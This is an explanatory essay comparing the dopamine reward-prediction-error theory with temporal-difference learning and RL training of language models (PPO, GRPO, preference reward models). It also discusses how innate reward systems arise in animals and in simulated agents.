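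Dudhabhate and Costa report that even in the founding experiments, only 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded neurons behaved like this.

Macaques have fewer than 200,000 dopamine neurons, according to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017). But the fibres of these neurons spread throughout the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of its inputs, and into the frontal cortex, so they are well placed to broadcast a signal. A typical neuron fires between once every three seconds and eight times a second, and can reach 20 or 30 times a second in a burst. It has much less room to signal a negative error, because its firing rate can't fall below zero.

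Later experiments tested finer predictions. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reports that when juice comes late, the neurons pause at the original time and then fire a burst when the juice arrives, so they track when a reward is due as well as whether it is coming. The same surplus of juice also produces a larger burst in the range where a little more juice matters most to the monkey, as judged by its choices between gambles.

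Dopamine neurons also show Kamin's blocking effect. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which monkeys first learned that one picture meant juice. The experimenters then showed that picture together with a second one, followed by the same juice. They also showed a pair of new pictures followed by juice. When the monkeys later saw the pictures individually, their dopamine neurons responded strongly to the one from the new pair but not at all to the blocked one, although both had been followed by the same amount of juice.

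### Producing the signal artificially

Recordings cannot show that a signal causes learning, as *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out. The signal might instead result from learning elsewhere in the brain. To test whether dopamine signals cause learning, researchers needed to switch dopamine neurons on briefly without affecting their neighbours. Optogenetics made this possible by using a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons, which then respond to light from an optical fibre.

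Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, ran a blocking experiment on rats. The rats learned that one cue meant food, and then got this cue and a new one together with the same food. Rats normally learn little about the new cue in this setup, because the first cue already predicts the food. But when the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as the rats received the food, the rats later responded more to the new cue on its own, with the stimulation off.

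Silencing dopamine neurons can have the opposite effect. Nasser and colleagues describe rats that had learned two cues separately, each worth one food pellet. The rats then got both cues together with two pellets, as they should have expected, so there was nothing to unlearn. But when experimenters briefly silenced the dopamine neurons as the pellets arrived, the rats responded less to both cues afterwards, as though they had received less food than expected.

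These results show that dopamine can drive learning, but they leave open how the artificial burst does so in the rat. The burst might stand in for the error δ, or it might act as an extra reward, which would raise r and produce an error in the ordinary way. An extra reward should undo blocking much as Kamin's stronger shock did. Schultz cites a finding that fits the extra-reward explanation rather well. Once animals have learned that a cue leads to stimulation, leaving the stimulation out produces a dip in dopamine when it was due, as happens when expected juice is missing.

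It is also unclear whether the rats attached a value to the cue or learned that it goes with food, since either would send them looking for food. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments designed to separate these possibilities. The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned that cues led to food or to another cue. The rats linked the earlier cues to the events that followed, but the cues did not gain value, which is closer to model-based learning.

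An even more basic doubt concerns blocking itself. On one theory, animals learn about a blocked cue but respond weakly to it because they compare it with the stronger cue that accompanied it. In some experiments, animals began to respond to the blocked cue after researchers repeatedly presented the stronger one without the outcome. Nasser and colleagues call the evidence for this theory contradictory. They see the stimulation experiment as evidence that dopamine affects what animals learn, because the increased response to the blocked cue lasted after the stimulation ended.

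### Neurons that do not fit

Some dopamine neurons respond to movement, novelty or unpleasant events. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons differ in gene expression and activity depending on which part of the brain they project to, and that the activity of many is nothing like a prediction error. The neurons whose activity best matches a prediction error run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum.

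Some of the findings that don't fit the theory may come from how the experiments were designed. Alikaya and colleagues note that when monkeys see one picture that predicts juice and another that predicts something unpleasant, about 40 per cent of the neurons respond to the unpleasant one. Far fewer do when a sound predicts the juice and a picture predicts the unpleasant event. So the monkeys' neurons may briefly be treating one picture like another. The timing fits this explanation, because the neurons' very fast response, within 50 to 90 milliseconds, does not depend on value, while a later one does. Schultz accepts that dopamine does several jobs but thinks it still signals prediction error. He may be right, but a theory that leaves out the early response, the slow changes and the neurons with other targets is much narrower than the claim that dopamine signals prediction error.

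Ordinary temporal-difference learning keeps a single estimate for each state, which settles at the average of what follows. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps many estimates for the same state, some optimistic and some pessimistic, so it learns the range of possible rewards as well as their average.

Suppose a cue is followed by either nothing or 10 drops of juice, with equal chances. A predictor that learns equally fast from good and bad surprises settles at 5 drops. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at 7.5, because three times the upward error of 2.5 equals the downward error of 7.5. One that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles at 2.5. If the animal then gets 6 drops, the three predictors have errors of +1, −1.5 and +3.5. A researcher who expected all neurons to signal the same error would instead see some signal a positive error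 and others a negative one.

The method came from machine learning. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed in 2017 that it improved agents' play in Atari games. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues looked for the same pattern in recordings of neurons in mice that received varying amounts of reward. Different neurons switched from suppression to excitation at different reward sizes. Neurons that switched at larger rewards also reacted more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires.

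Two studies published in *Nature* in 2025 extended this work. Adam Lowet and colleagues found that neurons in the striatum of mice represented how variable a reward was, separately from its average. One major class of cells mainly represented the upper end of the range, and another the lower end. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine supply, the striatum still represented the average but lost its orderly representation of the range. Margarida Sousa and colleagues found that dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards, so together they carry information about when rewards will come and how large they will be.

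Heiko Schütt, Dongjae Kim and Wei Ji Ma proposed another explanation for the spread in 2024. They argued that a population of neurons with limited firing rates would spread out its switching points anyway, to represent rewards efficiently. The rule they derived for learning those points resembles the distributional one, so the two explanations may be compatible.

### Ramps and neutral cues

In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the striatum rises steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects. If dopamine signaled the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, this shouldn't happen, because a well-trained animal correctly predicts its progress at each step and the error should stay at zero. Some neuroscientists concluded that dopamine signals value itself, or motivation.

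Dudhabhate and Costa describe a fairly small change that lets prediction errors account for dopamine ramps. The error stays at zero only if the estimates rise at the rate set by the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, estimates of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on successive steps produce no error. If the animal's sense of distance makes the estimates rise more steeply, for example from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, then the errors are 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and dopamine ramps up. This explanation has to assume that something keeps the animal from correcting these errors. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* adds that ramps depend on how long the animal waits between trials, so an account based only on distance to the reward is incomplete.

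Learning about neutral cues is harder to explain. In sensory preconditioning, a rat first learns that one neutral cue, such as a tone, leads to another, such as a click. It then learns that the click means food, and afterwards it looks for food when it hears the tone, although the tone has never been paired with food. During the first stage, r and all the estimates are zero, so δ is zero too, however surprising the click is.

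Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in rats during all these stages (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*). In two parts of the striatum, dopamine release tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and reward. In the final test, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected a value that the rats could only have inferred.

This is difficult to reconcile with an error about reward. The signal followed how well the rats predicted the cue, which counts against the explanation that the click had some value because novelty is itself slightly rewarding. Dudhabhate and Costa list other findings that are hard to explain as reward errors. For example, dopamine neurons respond when a reward is of an unexpected kind but worth the same as the usual one. They think some of these results can't be reconciled with the standard theory.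 In one alternative they describe, dopamine signals prediction errors about many features of the world, of which value is only one. It would still be a teaching signal, but it would serve model-based learning at least as much as model-free learning.

### The time between rewards

The most radical challenge comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked how much a mouse learns from each pairing of a cue and a reward. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then got a drop of sugar water. Some had 50 pairings a day, a minute apart, while others had six, ten minutes apart. The researchers counted how many pairings it took before the mice began to lick in response to the tone, before the sugar water arrived.

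The mice with ten times fewer pairings learned ten times as much from each. The same held when the researchers added groups with other intervals, up to a point:

| Time between pairings | Pairings needed | Pairings × interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 minute | 94 | 1.6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 1.4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 3.6 hours |

Mice learned just as well when nine out of ten pairings were removed. Dopamine followed the same pattern. A response to the tone emerged after about 36 pairings at one-minute intervals and after fewer than four at ten-minute intervals. The rule did not hold at one-hour intervals, where the mice still learned very fast but needed more than the 1.3 pairings it predicted. A separate experiment with shocks showed the same scaling over a threefold range of intervals.

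Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that got only six pairings a day at one-minute intervals learned as slowly as those that got 50, so the slower learners weren't just full of sugar water. Keeping mice in the apparatus for an extra 55 minutes each day did not speed up their learning, and adding irrelevant tones to the ten-minute intervals did not slow learning.

Surprisingly, when only half of the tones led to sugar water, mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half the usual number. The rewards were about two minutes apart instead of one, but the time between tones had not changed, so it was the time between rewards that mattered.

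In temporal-difference learning, α is a number that the modeller picks, and nothing in the theory ties it to the time between rewards. Namboodiri's group offers a model that works backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal asks how often the cue came before it. It then uses Bayes' rule to convert the answer into a prediction:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a tone preceded all 10 rewards but sounded 20 times. The share of rewards preceded by the tone is 1, and the ratio of rewards to tones is 10/20. Multiplying them shows that the tone predicts the reward half the time. The animal updates the share only when a reward comes, but it updates the ratio continuously. For the calculation to work, both must cover the same period. If rewards are ten times rarer, each must therefore shift the share ten times as much, and the mice followed this rule. In this model,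 dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning rather than carrying a reward prediction error.

A second piece of evidence is the order in which dips and bursts appear. On the second trial of the worked example, the light's onset still produces no error, but leaving out the juice would produce an error of −0.5, because the delay gains value before the cue does. Dips at missing rewards should therefore appear no later than bursts at the cue. But in the mice that got sugar water after half of the tones, the burst at the tone appeared after an average of 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after 107. However, Schultz cites experiments in which a small dopamine signal moved gradually back from the reward to the cue, as the worked example predicts.

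Burke and colleagues compared several models on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better. Their own model scored 347 and the temporal-difference model scored 446. When they let the temporal-difference model scale its learning rate with the time between rewards, its score improved to 353, although it still took longer to learn at long intervals and got the size of the final dopamine response wrong. Most of the gap therefore came from the lack of a rule for setting the learning rate. The researchers call such a change ad hoc, which is fair, since temporal-difference learning gives no reason for it. But a missing rule is a smaller fault than a wrong error signal. The results also call for some caution, because the team that proposed the backward-looking model ran these tests and some groups had only five or six mice.

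Defenders had already answered an earlier version of the model. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that an odour led to water three times out of four. They then gave some of the mice extra water without warning, and these mice licked less at the odour and had a weaker dopamine response to it. Other mice, which got the same extra water after a different odour, kept licking as before, and their dopamine response fell much less. A measure calculated by looking back from the water to the first odour is the same for both groups, so by itself it can't explain why they differed.

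Temporal-difference learning can explain the weaker response to the odour if the animal also assigns a value to the time between trials. Unannounced water makes that time more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement. If the odour is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth nothing, the error at the odour is 0.75. If waiting comes to be worth 0.4, the error falls to 0.35. When another odour announces the extra water, that odour gains most of the value and the value of waiting stays low. Qian and colleagues had to choose how to represent the time between trials, and some of the representations they tried led to wrong predictions. But neural networks they trained by temporal differences developed a representation much like their best one, which makes it less likely that they chose it only because it fit the results.

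In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that mice treat two odours that precede the same water as one kind of cue. If so, every drop of water in the second group would still follow a cue of that kind, which would protect the learned association between the first odour and water. This explanation may be right, and it is worth testing with cues that mice are unlikely to confuse, such as an odour and a sound.

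None of this resolves the question of the learning rate. Burke and colleagues included the time between trials in their temporal-difference model, but it still did not produce the scaling. For now, there is good evidence that the activity of many dopamine neurons resembles a reward prediction error in simple tasks, and growing evidence that mice do not use the textbook algorithm to learn even those tasks. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the theory substantially or to abandon it.

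### What fills the same place in artificial agents

Some machines use the temporal-difference error directly. Programs trained with it have played backgammon and chess at master level, and many actor-critic systems use it both to correct the critic and to adjust the actor according to whether its last action went better or worse than expected.

John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a widely used method of this kind, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in 2017. When engineers use it on a language model, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). A score usually arrives only at the end. Suppose the critic's estimate for a half-written answer is 0.6, and the next token raises it to 0.8. With γ at 1 and no reward yet, the error is 0.2, and PPO makes that token more likely in similar contexts. If the finished answer then scores 1, the last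 step also has an error of 0.2. The tokens correspond to the light in the monkey experiment, and the final score corresponds to the juice.

In practice PPO estimates an action's advantage, or how much better it is than what the agent would normally do, by adding up the errors over many later steps, usually with less weight on distant ones. It also limits each update. With the usual setting, once an action's probability has risen from 10 to 12 per cent, raising it further in that round brings no benefit. This limit stops a lucky result from changing the policy too much, and nothing in the dopamine theory corresponds to it.

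The critic takes a lot of memory and computation because it is typically another network about as large as the language model itself. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even tokens that are part of a mistake the model later corrected.

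If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its success. Kamin's rats likewise learned almost nothing from a shock they fully expected. But GRPO calculates the group average afterwards from the other answers, so the average is not a prediction. The algorithm also keeps no value estimate for any state and never passes value back from one moment to an earlier one, so a language model trained with it learns from reward without a temporal-difference error.

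The comparison with an average or a critic also matters less to the outcome than one might think. In methods like these, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged. It makes them less noisy, so learning goes faster. The direction comes from the scores. (Dividing by the standard deviation is different, because it changes how much weight each question gets.)

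### How much the match shows

Sutton and Barto built temporal-difference learning by extending the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which Rescorla and Wagner had designed to fit the behaviour of rats and rabbits. A theory made to fit how animals learn is more likely than a random algorithm to resemble what happens in their brains. Some accounts come close to describing a striking coincidence, in which computer scientists invented an algorithm and neuroscientists then found it in the brain. Starkweather and Uchida, for example, write in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors* that temporal-difference learning was originally developed for computer science.

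The match is still some evidence, because nobody used recordings of dopamine neurons to design the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and many rules that fit the same behaviour would have predicted different firing. Distributional learning is stronger evidence, because its inventors were trying to improve scores in video games, and the matching pattern was found in mice only afterwards. The many replications of the original finding add less support than one might expect from their number. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly fits a simple temporal-difference model in tasks that such a model can solve, but departs from it in more complicated ones.

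The mechanisms also differ in ways that could matter. Dopamine neurons broadcast to large parts of the brain, whereas training a deep network involves calculating a separate correction for every connection. And if the finding about the time between rewards holds up, mice learn no more from fifty pairings in an hour than from six. Engineers generally expect a machine to learn more from more examples, and the clock time between examples makes no difference.

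The argument from evolution depends on its third premise, that engineers train agents with rewards and prediction errors much like those brains use. This reasonably describes part of how agents with a critic are trained. It holds for language models trained with GRPO only in the loose sense that results affect training more when they differ from the usual.

Even a perfect match would not determine what the learner comes to want, because the rule takes r as given. If the sign of r were reversed in the worked example, the same rule, with the same α and γ, would teach the monkey to dread the light. The same reward can also lead to different learned values. In his conversation with Middlebrooks, Namboodiri describes rats that see a lever slide out shortly before food arrives, whether or not they touch the lever. All of them learn that the lever signals food, but some wait where the food will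 appear, while others go to the lever and chew it.

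## Where an animal's rewards come from

A learning rule that takes r as given can't explain why a monkey finds juice rewarding but not gravel. That depends on the innate reward system, the largely inherited circuits that determine what counts as reward for an animal. These circuits vary between species. Cats, for example, show no interest in sugar, and geneticists found in 2005 that they have a broken copy of a gene for the sweet receptor.

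### Stand-ins for fitness

Natural selection shaped these circuits, but an animal can't learn from its number of offspring. Instead, it receives a constant stream of sights, tastes and aches. *Learning and evolution* points out that this stream reflects fitness only very indirectly, and suggests that evolution can turn parts of it into reinforcement signals that the animal generates itself.

These signals respond to proxies for fitness. Sweet food usually provides energy, but the sweetness itself rewards the animal. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Later that decade Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, even when only the wire one gave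 milk.

Some rewards are even further removed from bodily needs. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. The psychologist Clark Hull had argued that all reward comes from reducing a bodily need, or from things an animal has learned to associate with doing so. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such an association. Exploring also stays appealing without further pairings with food or comfort, whereas a learned reward fades.

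Rayo and Robson (2012) argue in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that selection did not produce animals that want only offspring because the relevant information is in two places. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for an animal, but only the animal can find out where the food is today. An inherited liking for food combines both kinds of information. In a related argument, the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006) concluded that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by wanting only descendants, but that an agent without it does better if it also wants food and sex.

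### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. Take a learning agent A, a set of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F, which scores its whole life. The search is for the reward function that gives the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it:

r\* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

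Here h is the history of one life, in which agent A learns from reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, without ever observing the fitness function F. E[F(h)] is the average fitness over many such lives, and argmax gives the r for which it is highest.

The obvious candidate is a fitness-based reward function, which gives a reward whenever fitness goes up. In one of the simulations, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one each time it ate. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink there was a one in ten chance at every step that thirst would return. The food and water changed corners from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn where to go. It learned by Q-learning, a model-free method that uses temporal-difference errors.

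The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Just fed, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Just fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most. In those rows, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because agents with too large a penalty avoided thirst but did not eat enough.

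Singh and colleagues found a larger gap with a model-based agent, a simulated bird looking for worms in three short corridors. The bird could see a worm only when they were on the same square. Each time it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird's model could not represent this, so the model kept predicting worms where the bird had found them before. Over 10,000 steps, birds with the fitness-based reward ate about one worm on average, while birds that moved at random ate 61.

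The best reward function produced 409. It rewarded eating with a weight of 0.147 and novelty with a weight of 0.989. The novelty term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action repeated immediately earned nothing from this term, and one repeated after ten steps earned 0.9 before weighting. The bird therefore kept searching all three corridors, even though its model of the worms' locations was still wrong.

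The best reward function must do at least as well as the fitness-based one, because the search includes the fitness-based one. The simulations show how much better it can do when the learner has a short life or a poor model. With unlimited time, full information and a suitable algorithm, the fitness-based reward would be good enough. Singh and his colleagues found their reward functions by trying thousands of them, but natural selection is not guaranteed to find the best one.

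### Evolving a reward function

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an earlier simulation that tested whether agents could learn when their only feedback was natural selection, through births and deaths. The agents lived in a world of plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The action network determined the agent's moves and changed as it learned. If the evaluation rose after a move, that move became more likely, and if it fell, less likely.

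Agents that judged their situations badly learned to do harmful things and tended to die before reproducing. Singh and colleagues note that the evaluation network was closer to an inherited value estimate than to a reward function.

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of agent and found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than those with only one. But they reported no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, stopping a trial if its population was still alive after 2,000 steps.

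| Kind of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination of evolution and learning again did better than either alone, but it beat learning alone by only 6 per cent. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, possibly because 2,000 steps leave little time for selection. The design of the agents also matters. When the researchers replaced the action network with a short list of adjustable rules, evolution alone did beat random movement, at 1,013 steps.

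Ackley and Littman also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit. At first, selection preserved the genes for judging plants to be good more strictly than the genes for moving towards them. Once agents were born with a tendency to approach plants, this reversed, and the evaluation genes began to drift. Selection maintains an inherited reward only while learning from it affects survival or reproduction. For this reason, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an animal's means of evaluating its actions must evolve together with the actions.

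The rewards that evolve also depend on the environment. In the simulation described in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), too much food stopped rewards from evolving, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed where in the brain the inherited part sits. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain according to whether a part learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless at first and becomes useful only with experience. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.)

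| | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum | Hypothalamus, brainstem |
| Share of human brain volume | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
| What it starts with | Learning algorithms with random settings | Specific inherited reactions and drives |

The steering subsystem triggers some reactions directly, such as vomiting and goosebumps. It also sends training signals, including reward, to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a human brainstem rewards high status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. This fits the role that Bennett gives the hypothalamus in early vertebrates.

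Both subsystems need their own access to the senses. A dark shape expanding overhead may be a bird of prey, and a mouse that had to learn this by trial and error might be killed first. Byrnes says that mice have an inherited detector for such shapes in the brainstem, wired directly to a circuit for running away. The brainstem has its own visual area, the superior colliculus. The visual cortex may also learn to recognise these shapes, but different neurons will do so in different mice.

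Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and that fruit flies have something similar. He rejects the similar-sounding but discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution added a mammal's reasoning brain on top of a reptile's instinctive one.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, supports the split with evidence from cell types. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort millions of cells by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning algorithm can grow by repeating the same few units, whereas every inherited reaction needs its own circuit. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells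 in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or behaviour typical of social isolation.

This is evidence that the genome specifies the deep regions in more detail, but it is weaker evidence that they amount to a reward function. Swallowing, one of the preprint's examples, involves dozens of muscles and precise timing with the breath, so it would need specialised cells whether or not they had anything to do with reward. The thalamus also has very diverse cells, but it is on neither of the preprint's two lists. The preprint is also not independent confirmation, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the concept and thank him for help with the writing.

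Neuroscientists dispute parts of this picture, including the role of the amygdala and how much is built into the cortex and hippocampus. In 2014 Cory Root and colleagues silenced part of the amygdala in mice and disrupted their inborn attraction to some smells and avoidance of others, which would be surprising if the amygdala learned from scratch. Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rather than clever learning. When rat pups first leave the nest, they already have cells that track which way they are facing and cells that respond to particular places. But monkeys that Margaret Livingstone's group raised without seeing faces did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to them.

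The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that emotions such as fear and sadness each have an inborn circuit. Byrnes replies that he doesn't expect innate drives to match English words. Other critics accept that the brain produces its own evaluations but object to calling the process reinforcement learning, because the term suggests that animals maximise a discounted sum of future rewards.

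Even if these objections are right, animals still need some inherited source of reward. But the objections make it uncertain which parts of the brain that source includes, and they count against Byrnes's strongest claim, that every motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. If the amygdala contributes its own inborn likes and dislikes, the claim is true only if "steering subsystem" means any part of the brain that produces inborn motivation.

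### Hunger and the size of a reward

The innate reward system also depends on the body's condition. Rats usually react to very salty water with signs of disgust, but rats that are short of salt react as though it tasted good. In 2016, Jackson Cone and colleagues found that strong salt water in the mouth triggered dopamine release in rats that lacked salt but not in rats that had enough.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin put this into mathematical form in 2014. The body has a target level for things like energy, water and temperature. Drive, D, measures how far the body is from its targets, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

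r = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple version, D is the square of the distance from the target. Suppose a meal supplies 2 units of energy. For an animal that is 10 units short, the reward is 10² − 8² = 36. For one that is 3 units short, the reward is 3² − 1² = 8. If the animal is 1 unit short, the meal takes it 1 unit past the target, and the reward is 1² − 1² = 0. For a full animal, the meal is a punishment, with a reward of 0² − 2² = −4.

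An animal digests food too slowly to learn from the effects which mouthful helped, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain predicts the benefit of food from its taste and smell. On this assumption, a rat can find saccharin rewarding because it tastes sweet, even though it has no calories.

Recordings from AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that drive hunger, also show such a prediction. These neurons quieten as soon as a hungry mouse finds food, before it has swallowed anything. When researchers switch them on in a mouse that has just eaten, it starts eating again within minutes. Byrnes describes hunger as a small program in which a shortage of food makes eating more rewarding, lowers fertility, slows growth and dulls pain.

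Drive reduction explains why the reward from food can't be a fixed number, but it can't be the whole explanation of reward, because it doesn't account for a monkey working to look out of a window.

### Imprinting

A newly hatched chick needs to stay close to its mother, but its genes can't contain a picture of her. It learns whom to follow through filial imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees early in life. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in the 1930s by getting goslings to follow him.

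Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues at Cambridge separated the inherited part from the learned part. They hatched chicks in the dark and later gave them a choice between a stuffed hen and a red box. Over the first day or two, even chicks that had seen neither came to prefer the hen. But the preference was broad. A jumbled hen was attractive as long as the head and neck were intact, and the chicks did not prefer a hen to a duck or even to a polecat, which eats chickens.

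The learned part is much more precise. Chicks can learn to prefer one stuffed hen to another, and can also become attached to the red box if they see it first. Damage to a small region of the forebrain impairs these learned preferences but leaves the general attraction to hen-like things intact. Normally, the crude detector directs the chick towards its mother, because she is usually the only thing nearby with a head and neck. The forebrain can then learn what she in particular looks like.

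Ducklings may learn something even more abstract. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik let ducklings follow a pair of objects that were either identical or different. Ducklings that had followed two identical spheres later tended to follow two identical pyramids rather than a cube and a longer block. Other researchers have questioned the statistics. If the result is right, the birds learned the relation between the objects as well as their appearance, and an inborn detector for heads and necks does not represent that relation.

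Imprinting has at least some connection to reward. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese reported in 1969 that day-old chicks and ducklings with no earlier attachment learned to step on a pedal that turned on a flashing light. Researchers disagree about whether imprinting requires reward or whether seeing the object is enough.

### What the genome can't specify

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome can't directly make people afraid of death. The sight of a looming shape or the taste of sugar reaches the brain by a predictable route, so inherited wiring can attach a reaction to it. But a child has to learn the concept of death, and that learning sets connections in the child's own brain, so genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent the concept. An inherited circuit therefore can't detect thoughts of death and respond with fear. By the same reasoning,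 the genome can't directly reward honesty.

Byrnes makes the same argument about grades, debt, popularity and soy sauce, but he adds that the steering subsystem may still respond to such things if information about them can reach it. In imprinting, for example, the genome does not need to specify which neurons will represent the mother if it can supply a crude detector that usually identifies her correctly. Jacob Cannell, another writer on alignment, has suggested that human values might develop in a similar way, with simple inborn signals picking out the learned concepts that best match them.

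A second possible way round the problem is that learned knowledge sometimes ends up in a predictable place. Writing is far too recent for people to have evolved a brain region for it, yet in most people who can read, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responds to written words. The patch is in much the same place in everyone, so inherited wiring could in principle connect to it. But that wiring could only pick out writing in general, not a particular word such as "debt".

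Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied to Turner and his collaborators later in 2022 with evidence from behaviour genetics. Identical twins share nearly all of their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, genes probably explain some of the differences between people. A common estimate of heritability, the share of the variation that genes account for, is:

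heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlations for some attitude are 0.6 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins, heritability is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Estimates around this size are common for religiosity, political attitudes and other values. Miller pointed out that the heritability of many traits rises as people grow up, and that the home siblings share often accounts for little of the difference between adults. He thought this was hard to reconcile with the idea that people build their values mainly from experience.

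His evidence counts against a theory in which upbringing is the main influence, but it doesn't refute Turner's argument, which is about how genes exert their influence. Twin studies have found that the amount of television children watch is partly heritable, even though no gene contains the concept of television. Genes might make one child more restless or more sociable than another, and those differences would affect how rewarding each child finds watching television. Byrnes has responded similarly, arguing that inherited differences in drives lead people to different values even when they learn by the same algorithm.

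To settle this, researchers would need to know whether inherited drives and learning settings can explain all the heritable differences in values, or whether the genome also shapes values more directly. Twin correlations can't distinguish these possibilities. Experiments like the ones on chicks could, but raising children in the dark would be unethical.

### Rewards for artificial agents

An engineer can write a reward function directly instead of waiting for natural selection to produce one. When a task has a definite result, a program can check it and assign the reward. A chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a language model can be rewarded when its code passes a set of tests or its answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

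For tasks such as giving helpful advice, engineers often train a second network to predict human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to give each answer a score. In the usual method, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is about 73 per cent. The score then serves as the reward. This reward comes from judgements about answers, whereas the reward a hungry animal gets from food depends on the state of its body.

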